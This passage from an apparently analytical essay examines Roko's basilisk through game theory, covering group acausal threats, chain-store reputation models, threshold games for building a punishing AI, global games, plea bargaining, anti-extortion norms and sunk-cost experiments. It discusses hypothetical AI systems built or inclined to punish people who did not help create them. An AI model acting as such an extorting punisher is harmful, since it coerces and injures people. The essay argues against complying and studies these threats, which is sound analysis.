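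Armstrong says that if all defendants were updateless, they would all refuse and prosecutors would stop making such threats. If only some were updateless, but everyone was rational and could read minds, prosecutors would still leave the updateless ones alone, because punishing them would not affect anyone else's decision. Neither condition holds in practice.

Some commenters replied that updateless agents could band together, set up a fund to protect one another, and make their membership clear. Another objected that this works only if they are a large part of the population, and that ten of them among 1,000 causal decision theorists would still be vulnerable. The numerical example supports this objection, because if the 1,000 all complied, the threatener would gain 10,000 from them and lose only 20 by punishing the ten.

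A further reply was that even ten could escape if the blackmailer could reliably tell them apart from everyone else. But the others would have to know this, or they might see the ten go unpunished and conclude that they could refuse too. Sparing the ten saves the blackmailer 20, but it loses 24 if just two of the 1,000 then refuse and it punishes them. So whether refusers can protect themselves depends partly on what the compliers believe.

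One commenter doubted that prosecutors pay attention to any of this. In his view, they might as well be running a short script that threatens everyone with multiple charges, accepts guilty pleas, and punishes whoever is left as harshly as possible. Another answered that prosecutors follow the script because it works and would change it if it stopped working. But that would take more than a few stubborn defendants. Either most defendants would have to refuse to plead guilty, or trials would have to be expensive enough for prosecutors to notice.

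Losses from punishing refusers matter just as much to an acausal threatener. If it lost 50 on each refuser instead of 2, it would need five sixths of the targets to comply rather than one sixth. A commenter pointed out that American courts could not cope if defendants stopped accepting plea bargains, which by some estimates settle more than 90% of cases. He recalled an attempt to organise a mass refusal in one court district, but not how it ended. He guessed that it failed because each defendant would have done better by taking the deal.

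Armstrong's conclusion seems right for a small minority of updateless agents whom the threatener can't or won't treat separately. It doesn't show that updateless agents should give in to every threat against a group. They should still refuse if there are enough of them to make the threat unprofitable. An acausal threatener may also have less reason than a prosecutor to make examples of people.

### A population of different reasoners

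Topper's model contains no threats, but it shows how much the mix of reasoners can matter. His agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Some agents always cooperate, and others always defect, as a causal decision theorist would. Agents following FDT cooperate only if they are confident enough that their opponent also follows FDT. Each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time in the main version. Agents with high scores are more likely to reproduce, and those with low scores to die.

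When the three types start in equal numbers, FDT agents score 6.8 on average in the first generation, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT then spreads through the population. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never find cooperation worthwhile and do no better than defectors. They begin to take over once the signal is right about 65% of the time.

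Topper also started a population with 90% causal decision theorists. FDT still took over, but only because he allowed a few agents in each generation to change type at random. Without these mutations, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. He reports that FDT agents behaved like the causal decision theorists until the two groups were about equal in size, and only then began cooperating with one another.

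An FDT minority facing a group threat would have the same reason to behave like everyone else. In a population of 1,000 compliers, 100 FDT agents who refused together would lose 100 each and achieve nothing, so they should comply. They would need at least 834 agents to stop the threat. A minority that refused on principle would do much worse than the compliers around it, and in an evolutionary model it would tend to die out. Topper's result therefore does not support refusing regardless of what others do. His FDT agents succeed because they cooperate only when enough of the agents they meet are likely to do the same.

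### Who is watching

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. He imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one of them resists, the extorter can burn down that person's shop and frighten the other nineteen into paying in full. The extorter may even hope that someone resists, because making one example could be cheaper than collecting twenty part-payments. A target known never to give in on principle is safe if nobody else is involved, but not if nineteen others are watching.

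He contrasts this with brinksmanship, by which he means threatening to wreck a deal unless one gets better terms. This kind of threat is less useful when others are watching, because a reputation for wrecking deals drives other partners away. Victims of extortion, by contrast, can't simply choose to deal with someone else.

His analysis of extortion depends on how many parties there are on each side.

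| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| **One extorter** | A contest like the Cold War, in which only the two sides' credibility with each other matters | Extortion works well, because punishing one target frightens the rest |
| **Many extorters** | The target should resist even at great cost, since giving in would attract others | Hard to predict, with several patterns that can each be stable |

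The basilisk story appears to belong in the top right cell, where resistance is hardest, or in the bottom right if there are rival threateners. But if the targets all decide alike, they are in some ways a single target, because punishing one won't frighten another into deciding differently. That would move the story into the left-hand column.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make extortion less feasible, considers a threat to several people who share the same values. If a single punishment would harm all of them, each may hold back in the hope that the others will comply, and anyone who does comply may still suffer because someone else refused. Complying is therefore less attractive than in the numerical example, where each target can protect herself by complying.

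In Armstrong's example, all twenty targets can see the burnt shop. He doesn't explain in detail why an extorter would keep burning shops as it ran out of people to frighten, a problem economists had studied since the 1970s.

### The chain store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten set out the problem in *The chain store paradox* (1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another and know what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

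Selten showed that, according to game theory, this plan fails. In the twentieth and last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share the market and the last rival will open. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so every rival opens and the chain never fights. Selten (1974) called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory.

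If a threatener faced its 1,000 targets one at a time, the argument would apply to it as well. It wouldn't spend 2 on punishing the last refuser, so it wouldn't punish the one before, and all 1,000 targets could safely refuse. This reasoning requires a known last target. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless series of rivals, a firm can sustain a policy of always fighting. But never fighting is also stable then, as are countless patterns in between, so the theory no longer predicts much.

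### A small chance of a committed punisher

The unravelling also requires everyone to be certain that the chain dislikes price wars. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, instead assume a small chance that it enjoys them. In one of their examples, a chance of one in 1,000 keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain. Even a chain that dislikes price wars would fight in those towns to keep its rivals unsure.

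Their solution fits the numerical example exactly. Suppose each target thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the threatener is committed, meaning it punishes every refuser even when this leaves it worse off. Otherwise it is an ordinary threatener, which loses 2 by punishing and so punishes only if it expects to gain more later as a result. The targets decide in turn, and each sees what happened to those before her.

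| Targets left, including the one deciding | Chance that the threatener would punish her for refusing | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 100% | Complies |
| Three | 40% | Complies |
| Two | 2% | Refuses |
| One, after it spared the previous refuser | 0% | Refuses |
| One, after it punished the previous refuser | 5% | May do either |

If an ordinary threatener always punished the second-to-last target for refusing, the last target would learn nothing from the punishment. She would still put the chance of a committed punisher at 0.1% and refuse, so the threatener would lose 2 for nothing. If an ordinary threatener never punished the second-to-last target, a punishment would prove that the threatener was committed. The last target would then comply, so an ordinary threatener could gain 10 by giving up 2 to imitate a committed one.

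There is only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. In it, an ordinary threatener punishes her about 1.9% of the time. Adding the 0.1% chance that the threatener is committed makes the total chance of punishment about 2%. If the last target sees a punishment, she raises her estimate that the threatener is committed from 0.1% to 5%, just enough to make her indifferent between complying and refusing.

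An ordinary threatener has more to gain from keeping up the pretence when more targets are left. The first 998 targets comply, and it collects 9,980 without punishing any of them. If the 0.1% were zero, all 1,000 would refuse.

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results by assuming that rivals aren't quite sure the firm is choosing rationally. They also calculate how often rivals would test a firm that always fought. In the numerical example, someone refuses only if she thinks punishment is at most 5% likely. If the threatener punishes her, everyone watching should raise their estimate of the probability that it is committed to punishing by a factor of at least 20. If that estimate starts at 0.1%, two punishments raise it to at least 40%, and nobody refuses again. Even if it starts at one in a million, at most four people will ever refuse.

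Knowing that a threatener would rather not punish may not help a target much. Kreps and Wilson, crediting Milgrom, note that every rival can know that the chain store dislikes price wars and still stay out, as long as they aren't sure the others know it too. The chain might fight a rival who knows this in order to deter others who may not.

Each target in these models decides only once, so she gains nothing from a reputation for refusing. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival who returns repeatedly and might also be tough. The two sides then fight until one gives in. An organisation that represented many targets could be such a rival, but an isolated person can't.

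### When nobody can see the punishments

Milgrom and Roberts say that a reputation can develop only if people are unsure about one another's options or motives and can observe past behaviour. Targets of an acausal threat are certainly unsure about the threatener, but they can't observe anything it has done.

If the 1,000 targets decided in turn without learning what had happened to anyone else, punishing one of them couldn't change what the next one did. An ordinary threatener would therefore punish nobody, and each target would face only the 0.1% risk that the threatener was committed to punishing refusers. That is well below 5%, so all of them should refuse, even though the same 0.1% risk led 998 of them to comply when they could learn what had happened to earlier targets.

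A commitment that targets work out for themselves may not be an effective substitute for making examples of refusers. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) studied a chain store that has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan for all its towns. Its rivals can see every price war, but they learn about the plan only through a signal that is occasionally wrong. Adolph and Wolfstetter found that even a very small chance of error makes the commitment useless, so every rival opens and the chain never fights.

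The reason is that rivals already expect a particular plan, so they attribute any other signal to error. Suppose they expect the plan to include price wars. A chain that can't bind itself will imitate the plan until the last of these wars, so the rival in the town where that war is planned can't tell which kind of chain it faces. The rival opens anyway, which makes planning the war pointless. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that involve chance, though such plans might preserve some of the value of committing.

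A person's guess about a future AI is a far noisier signal than theirs. If the AI takes her beliefs as given, it gains nothing by committing to punish her. This result doesn't apply to a threatener like Bob, who treats his decision and Alice's prediction as linked. But then the threat again depends on whether the target can predict the threatener's decision.

How much people need to see for a reputation to form is less clear. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) finds that a reputation can fail to form when newcomers see what other people chose but only a little of the long-lived player's own past behaviour, because the newcomers learn too slowly from one another's choices. But *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds that in some games a patient player can profit from its reputation even if people know only how often it took each action recently. Someone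 who believes many others have complied is closer to the newcomers in the first paper, except that she has seen none of the threatener's behaviour.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener whose punishments lie far in the future also can't show its resolve by carrying out part of the threat now, as a kidnapper or a gangster can.

If nobody sees the punishment, the only remaining argument for it is the one from prediction. In that argument, the only compliers who matter are those who would have detected a bluff and refused. With 300 compliers and 700 refusers, punishment would be worthwhile only if more than 140 of the 300 could detect a bluff, and nobody has shown that anyone can.

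## When compliance is what makes the threat real

A punishing AI that doesn't exist yet will exist only if people build it. A target may therefore fear that enough other people will help to build it, and that it will then punish her. This fear is mostly of other people and has nothing to do with predictions, so a causal decision theorist can share it.

### Builders who fear one another

In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked why the basilisk needed acausal trade. Someone who buys shares in a company, which then builds an AI that rewards its shareholders, has made an ordinary investment. Punishment could work the same way. People might design an AI to punish everyone who didn't help build it, so they would know what it would do. Each would join for fear that others would finish it first. The commenter thought the argument followed from its premises, but saw no strong reason to believe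 anyone would build such an AI.

A threatener would otherwise gain nothing by punishing people once it exists, but in this version its builders can write the punishment into its goals. The builders could still bluff by announcing a punisher and leaving the punishment out. But other people could at least question them and watch the project grow, which nobody can do with an AI in another universe.

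Another commenter, replying to Horosphere, agreed that the popular worry has roughly this form but found it somewhat silly. Before people can be trapped in a race to build a punisher, they have to agree that the AI will be one. Reaching that agreement is a difficult coordination problem, especially since they would be deliberately aiming at a menacing result.

Horosphere answered that nobody has to choose a punisher, since almost any AI might want people to have helped it exist. That may be true, but an AI that nobody designed to punish must decide for itself whether to do so, and the difficulties about bluffing then apply again. Horosphere also suggested that the fame of Roko's post might make the simplest basilisk a *Schelling point*, an option people settle on because each expects the others to. Fame does matter more when the helpers have read the same posts, but a famous design helps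 them coordinate only if they already expect one another to build a punisher.

People who build real AI systems sometimes reason in a similar way. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes someone deciding whether to deploy a model that has a 1% chance of threatening humanity, when calling it off would badly damage her career. If she thinks others will take the same risk anyway, her restraint seems to achieve even less. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions whether builders are so trapped. She notes that four of the people who appear to be giving in to the race also say AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and asks what exactly the difficulty is.

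The commenter who answered Horosphere also argued that a ban on AIs that kill everyone should be easier to agree on than a ban on punishers that reward their helpers. An AI that kills everyone doesn't spare its builders, so nobody gains by building it when others have stopped. The commenter still thought agreement on the easier ban looked barely feasible, because the danger isn't obvious to everyone.

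### A threshold of 400 helpers

Suppose the punishing AI will exist only if at least 400 of the 1,000 targets help to build it. As before, helping means a loss of 5 and being punished means a loss of 100. If the AI is built, it punishes only the targets who didn't help.

| | Fewer than 400 others help | At least 400 others help |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps** | −5 | −5 |
| **She refuses** | 0 | −100 |

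If nobody helps, a single person who started helping would lose 5 and gain nothing. If everybody helps, a single person who stopped would lose 100 instead of 5, because the other 999 would still build the AI. Both are therefore equilibria, and all 1,000 people are better off in the one where nobody helps. Exactly 400 helpers is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could save 5 by withdrawing, which would stop the project.

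Horosphere's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit this case, because a target does better by refusing if fewer than 400 others help. A target who is confident enough that the others will refuse can refuse too without sacrificing herself for the group.

Let *p* be the chance that at least 400 others help. She loses 100*p* on average if she refuses and 5 if she helps, so if she cares only about herself, she should help when *p* is above 5%. If exactly 399 others help, her help is decisive, but she still loses only 5 by helping because the AI would spare her.

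So believing that many others will help does favour compliance here. If a target is 90% sure that 600 others will help, her expected loss from refusing is at least 90. Her reason to comply is that those people would be building the thing that punishes her, not that so many people must be right or that their efforts would otherwise go to waste.

Only people who help bring about a punisher make the threat more real, though. Someone who loses sleep over the basilisk, or gives money to AI safety research because of it, hasn't necessarily helped. A target who counts everyone who seems frightened will overestimate *p*, perhaps by a lot.

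### What the 5% figure leaves out

The calculation ignores harm to others. If exactly 399 others help, her help brings the AI into existence, and the 600 refusers lose a total of 60,000. Suppose she thinks every number of other helpers from 0 to 999 is equally likely. There is then a 60% chance that at least 400 will help, so helping saves her 55 on average. But there is also a 0.1% chance that exactly 399 will help, so her helping costs the refusers 60 on average. If she counts their losses equally with her own, she should refuse.

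If she thinks there is only a 10% chance of 400 other helpers, helping saves her 5 on average. If she is impartial, she should then refuse whenever her chance of being decisive is above one in 12,000. These figures include only the punishments, and an AI designed to torture people might do much other harm.

She may also doubt that the AI would spare her if she helped. Let *s* be the chance that it spares someone who helped. If we ignore the small chance that she is decisive, helping is worthwhile only if *p* times *s* is above 5%. If *s* is 50%, *p* has to be above 10%. If *s* is below 5%, helping isn't worthwhile even when the AI is certain to exist. For the AI that kills its builders along with everyone else, *s* is zero.

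Rival projects weaken the argument further. Suppose ten groups each want to build a different punisher, which would spare only the people who helped that group. Only one group can succeed, and each has a 4% chance. A target who helps nobody faces a 40% chance of punishment. If punishment does her 100 units of harm and helping a group does her 5, helping one group lowers her expected harm from punishment by only 4 units, and helping all ten would do her 50 units of harm while sparing her an expected 40. If the groups merged into one with a 40% chance of success, helping it would leave her 35 units better off. This illustrates the commenter's point about coordination, since the threat becomes strong only when people agree on which punisher to build.

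### Which equilibrium people would reach

A target who knows there are two equilibria still doesn't know which one to expect. Theorists use *global games* to try to predict this by assuming that people are slightly uncertain about their situation. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved the basic result for two-player games in which each player has two options.

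*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains it with an example from van Damme and Carlsson. Two people decide whether to invest. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays *θ* if both invest and *θ* − 1 if only one does. If both know that *θ* is, say, 0.3, then both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

Now suppose each person sees only a slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever she expects the other to do. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other's estimate is lower than hers, and probably low enough to keep the other out. She would lose on average by investing, so she stays out too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher estimates, up to ½. A matching argument starts with people whose estimates are above 1, who invest whatever they expect the other to do, and works down to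 ½. So each person invests only if her estimate is above ½, although both would gain if both invested at any *θ* above 0.

Morris and Shin show that when there are many players, each can take a shortcut and assume that the share of others taking a given action is equally likely to be anything from none to all. She needn't believe this, but it leads her to the same choice as the full chain of reasoning, as long as the uncertainty is small and an option becomes more attractive when more people choose it.

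In the threshold example, this belief gives a 60% chance that at least 400 others will help, which is far above 5%, so the theory predicts that everyone helps. All 1,000 people would pay 5 to build a punisher that none of them wanted. Everyone would refuse if the project needed more than about 950 helpers, because the chance that enough others would help would then be below 5%. If 400 helpers were enough, everyone would refuse only if helping cost more than 60. Morris and Shin give bank runs as a real case in which fear of what others will do can force people into an outcome that is worse for all of them.

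Suppose each person has her own estimate of how many helpers the AI needs. Someone who thinks it will come to exist even if none of the 1,000 helps will certainly help. Someone with a slightly higher estimate expects people like the first to help, so she helps as well, and the same reasoning extends to estimates of up to 950. The argument therefore depends on someone who would help even if nobody else did. If everyone knows that the AI needs at least 100 helpers, there is no such person, and refusing can remain an equilibrium whatever the exact number is.

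Many people think that advanced AI will arrive whatever they do. But to start this chain, they would have to think it possible that an AI *designed to punish them* will arrive whatever they do, and that it will spare those who helped. The theory explains how a small doubt of this kind leads many people to help, but not why anyone would have that doubt in the first place.

### News that everyone hears

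The theory's single prediction also depends on how precise public information is. If it is precise enough compared with what people know privately, there can be several equilibria again. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this among the criticisms of the approach, since public information such as market prices can help people coordinate.

Public news has a second effect, because anyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too. Morris and Shin's 2000 survey describes a study of advertising during the Super Bowl, where the price per viewer is unusually high. It found that the advertisers who pay extra for a large audience sell things that people want partly because others buy them, such as beer or the Apple Macintosh. Viewers' knowledge that many others are watching is less useful for selling batteries, because their appeal depends less on who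 else buys them.

A famous article reporting that 300 people had joined a punisher project could reasonably frighten a target more than a friend who told her the same thing in private, because the article would also frighten other readers, some of whom might join. An equally famous article reporting that the project had failed to recruit anyone would reassure her, because it would also make other readers less afraid and so less likely to join. In this version of the threat, public claims about how many people have joined can partly determine how many more will.

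In laboratory experiments, people seem to do somewhat better than the theory predicts. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups whose members all had the same information with groups whose members each had private information. Those with common information deviated from the theory's prediction towards the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, which in the threshold example means that nobody helps. Changes in the payoffs still affected their behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, so a worse punishment or an easier way of helping should make people more inclined to help.

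### A prosecutor who can hold only a few trials

Other people's compliance can also make a threat more dangerous when the threatener already exists but can't punish many people. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, summarise a model of this that they published in 2009. They ask how a prosecutor with the resources to try only a few defendants persuades nearly all of them to plead guilty. They argue that a reputation for toughness wouldn't be enough if everyone knew she couldn't try all the defendants.

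Suppose a prosecutor has 1,000 defendants and can hold ten trials. A defendant loses 100 by going to trial and 5 by pleading guilty. If all of them refuse to plead guilty and she picks ten at random, each faces a 1% chance of trial and loses 1 on average. Refusing is the better choice as long as more than 200 people refuse. If only 100 do, each faces a 10% chance of trial and would do better to plead guilty.

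The prosecutor can remove the safe outcome by announcing the order in which she will try defendants. The first ten on her list know they will be tried if they refuse to plead guilty, so they plead. She still has ten trials available, so the next ten plead for the same reason. This continues down the list until all 1,000 have pleaded guilty without a trial. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one man with one bullet. They could overpower him by charging together, but he threatens to shoot whoever charges first.

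The list has to be fairly clear to defendants. Prosecutors usually pursue the most serious charges first, so a defendant accused of murder knows she is near the top. If defendants are unsure of their places, some may hold out, so the prosecutor needs enough resources for more trials.

An acausal threatener can't tell anyone whom it would punish first. Targets might guess that it would start with those who had understood the threat best, but most would have little idea of their place in the order. Suppose it could punish only ten people. A target who expected the other 999 to refuse would face a 1% risk if she refused, and should refuse as well. If she came to believe that 900 of them had complied, she would be one of 100 refusers, with a 10% risk, and should comply. The others' compliance would have raised her risk even though the threatener could still punish only ten people. As before,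 this assumes that the threatener would actually use its power to punish.

### Why a pledge to refuse might work

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar doubt that defendants could coordinate. Most of them don't know one another, they can't make an enforceable contract to refuse, and any of them could secretly break an agreement. Even a binding pledge would probably fail, because the prosecutor would drop most of the cases against those who signed but still try the people at the top of her list. Those people would therefore decline to sign, which would put the next group at the top, and that group would decline too.

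A pledge not to help build a punisher doesn't have this weakness. If 601 of the 1,000 targets refuse, at most 399 can help, and the AI never exists, so nobody can be at the top of its list. The organisers could also make the pledge take effect only once 601 people had signed, so the early signers would risk nothing. After that, anyone who broke it would lose 5 and gain nothing.

In reality, the number of people who might help isn't fixed at 1,000, so no number of pledges could guarantee the project would fail. But a few hundred pledges from people with the skills to build advanced AI would probably do more to stop it than millions from people without those skills.

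### Before and after the threshold

A target who hears that many people have complied needs to know whether their help is already enough to build the AI. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 have helped, their contributions can't be withdrawn, and the project needs another 150 helpers. If she thinks every number of further helpers among the other 749 is equally likely, the chance that the project gets enough help without her is 80%, up from 60% before anyone had helped. Past compliance affects her choice because it has brought the AI closer, so taking it into account is different from honouring a sunk cost.

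But the remaining targets can still stop the project, and her help could still be what completes it. Helping now spares her 75 on average, but the expected harm to the refusers has also risen, to 80. So an impartial target should still refuse, while a selfish one has more reason to help than before.

Now suppose 450 people have helped, and the project needs nothing more. Another helper makes no difference to whether the AI exists, so the target's choice neither protects nor harms the other refusers. It affects only how the AI will treat her. If the AI would still spare her for helping, she should help, whether she is selfish or impartial.

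But it is less clear why the AI would spare her at this stage. While the builders needed more helpers, they had a reason to promise them safety. Once they have enough, they gain nothing from another, and they may have designed the AI to punish everyone who hadn't joined by then. In that case, helping late would only add to her losses.

A target will rarely know for certain that the project has passed the threshold. Building an advanced AI takes years of work, so 450 people who helped last year haven't guaranteed that it will exist. They can stop, and each would have a reason to stop if she expected enough of the others to do so. A target who assumes that past compliance has settled the matter may give in while most of the work remains.

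### Norms against extortion

If people's choices depend on what they expect of one another, a widely shared norm against giving in could keep everyone refusing. Critch has proposed something similar for civilisations that can't communicate. They could work out which norms nearly all of them would endorse, and each would have some influence over the result. They could refuse certain kinds of trade altogether, much as countries impose embargoes. Critch calls the resulting pattern *acausal normalcy* because he expects many of the norms to resemble ordinary human ones. He thinks it is a mistake to concentrate instead on a deal with one particular agent, such as the basilisk.

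Critch's main examples concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, the walls of a home or a national border. A norm of getting consent before crossing them is simple, and anyone who thinks about it can easily imagine others thinking about it too. Critch argues that Payor's lemma lets people conclude that they should adopt a norm because others would adopt it on reflection, though this reasoning may seem circular. Extorting people by threatening to torture them would presumably violate such norms.

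*Roko's basilisk* reports a related suggestion that Yudkowsky made while discussing commitment races rather than the basilisk. He argues that sane agents should strongly oppose anyone who applies pressure by threatening to bring about the opposite of what others want, because they wouldn't want this to be a normal way to negotiate. One person who replied to Horosphere had already resolved to side against agents who make such threats and anyone who helps them. They also argued that a general rule against such threats is simpler, and so easier to converge on, than any of the peculiar reasons for making one.

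Horosphere worries that these norms might not protect humans, because they would develop among agents that understand one another well enough to reason acausally with some fluency, which humans can't do. People similarly recognise that animals can suffer, but exclude them from the bargaining because animals can't argue their case. Horosphere considers whether a superintelligence might restrain itself for fear of being excluded by some higher boundary in turn, and finds no way to be sure.

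One of Critch's readers raised similar doubts, adding that an agent with little to fear from others has less reason to be nice to them. Critch strongly suspects that the norms wouldn't control AI systems automatically, and says that acausal normalcy doesn't solve the problem of AI safety.

These are serious objections to relying on a superintelligence's goodwill. They matter less if people have to build the punisher, because the norm then needs to influence only the people who might help, and they can talk to one another. Suppose the norm lowers a target's estimate of the probability that 400 others will help from 8% to 3%. Refusing then becomes the better choice for her, even if no AI ever accepts the norm.

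Horosphere told the person who had resolved to oppose extortionists that the resolution would matter more if enough AI researchers made it too and seemed likely to succeed in aligning AI. If people have to build the punisher, the researchers' resolve would matter even if they seemed unlikely to align AI, because the project would lose the people it most needed.

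## Experiments and field records of threats to many people

Experiments can show how people behave when they believe that others have already complied or been punished, and records of real extortion can show whether threats become less common when many victims refuse. Neither can settle whether complying is rational, because people may follow a crowd by mistake, and refusing may help future victims but still be a bad choice for the person who refuses. The threats in these studies also all work causally. Unlike the target of an acausal threat, the victims know that the person threatening them exists, and they can often find out what happened to others.

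### Paying more because one has already paid

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer gave college students made-up decisions. In one, students imagined they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a ski trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that both trips were on the same weekend and that they couldn't return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip.

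In another scenario, the president of an airline company has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling one that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds. When an employee had only suggested such a plane, at a cost of $1 million, 10 of 60 students would have gone ahead. The answers were the same when the suggested plane cost $10 million.

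Neither comparison is quite fair, because only in the first story could the company get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million. The ski trip is a cleaner test than the more complicated stories, which Arkes and Blumer accept may allow other explanations.

Arkes and Blumer also asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41% among those who read that the project was nearly finished and 34% among those who read that it had not begun. Arkes and Blumer didn't know whether optimism made people want to continue or wanting to continue made them optimistic. Either would be a problem for someone who has complied with an acausal threat for years. If her past compliance led her to overestimate the risk of refusing by seven percentage points, that error alone would exceed the five-point threshold in the numerical example.

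Arkes and Blumer explain their results partly by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people value gains and losses. The theory says that each further loss feels less bad than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss of *x* feels as bad as √*x*. A payment of 5 then feels like 2.24 to someone who has lost nothing. For someone still dwelling on an earlier loss of 100, the same payment raises the feeling from 10 to about 10.25, an increase of only 0.25. People who have complied for years may therefore find each new payment easier to make, even if they can afford it less.

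The best-known evidence from outside the classroom is Arkes and Blumer's theatre study. They randomly varied the price for the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater. Some paid the normal $15, and others got a discount of $2 or $7. They excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

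### Larger and more recent tests

More recent evidence suggests that the sunk cost effect is small, at least when people make real choices. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price could have made the theatre ticket buyers expect better plays. They also note that field experiments on water purification, mosquito nets and extra tutorials found no such effect. But these experiments all used discounts, which people might regard as gains, so they may have had no loss to try to recover.

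In an online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid task that involved counting zeros. They knew in advance that the ticket would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned which only after agreeing to buy. They therefore couldn't infer anything about the task from the price, and the highest price left them with a clear loss. Paying $2 more led people to spend only 1.1 minutes longer on a task that lasted 13.8 minutes on average. This effect, 0.09 standard deviations, was on the edge of statistical significance.

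Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a field experiment on 11,328 YouTube videos. They changed the wait before viewers could skip an advertisement from the usual 5 seconds to either 0 or 10. If people honoured sunk costs, those who waited longer should have watched more of the video. Overall, the wait had no significant effect on how much they watched, but the share who left before the video started was 5.2 percentage points higher with the longest wait than with the shortest. Asking for more at the start can evidently drive people away before they have invested enough to feel committed.

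It is also hard to predict who will honour sunk costs. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) gave several stories of this kind, including Arkes and Blumer's, to 395 people in two experiments. People's answers to one story were only weakly related to their answers to the others, which suggests that the stories don't all measure one general tendency. Reliability scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. The effect may still be real, but someone who finishes a bad film because she paid for it won't necessarily keep complying with a threat.

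The participants in these studies were not being threatened, and they could see what they had bought. Someone who complies with an acausal threat never finds out whether complying protected her.

### Honouring what other people have paid

The people believed to have complied with an acausal threat or been punished are mostly strangers, so it matters whether sunk costs influence people's decisions even when someone else bore them. Olivola (2018) tested this in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, which reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants.

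The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes several of the scenarios. In one, you are at a potluck dinner and are full after a few bites of a rich slice of cheesecake. Either you or a friend bought the cake, which cost $15 on sale nearby or $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. People were more likely to say they would finish the slice if the cake had cost more, even when the friend had paid. In a later version, the buyer could also be a work acquaintance or a stranger, and how close the buyer was to the participant made no obvious difference.

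Olivola also found that it didn't matter whether the person who had paid would see what the participant did. This makes it less likely that people finish the cake only to be polite. It also suggests that a target could feel pressure from other people's sacrifices even if those people would never learn what she did.

A dislike of waste may explain the interpersonal sunk cost effect. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments with 1,481 participants, and some of the experiments used scenarios where the resources could be put to another use. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two more that measured what people did in a task instead of asking them to imagine a situation. If the effect occurs without waste, it can't be explained entirely by a wish to keep other people's sacrifices from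 being in vain, a wish Kelly thinks can be rational.

The cheesecake scenario is still an imperfect comparison. Participants were deciding whether to use something another person had already bought for them. A target who complies because others have complied is more like someone who buys a second expensive cake because a stranger bought the first. The scenario also varies how much one person paid, not how many people paid, so it can't show whether 600 compliers would influence a target more than one complier would.

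### Following the crowd in the laboratory

People may also follow others because they think the others know something. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory of cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light. Anderson and Holt chose an urn at random, and six people took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought had been chosen. Each earned $2 for a correct guess. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the order of the draws made one possible. Some of these cascades led people to the wrong urn.

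But people in such experiments may not follow others as readily as the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined the data from 13 experiments. When participants would have earned more by following others than by trusting their own information, they usually trusted their own information anyway. The average participant went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

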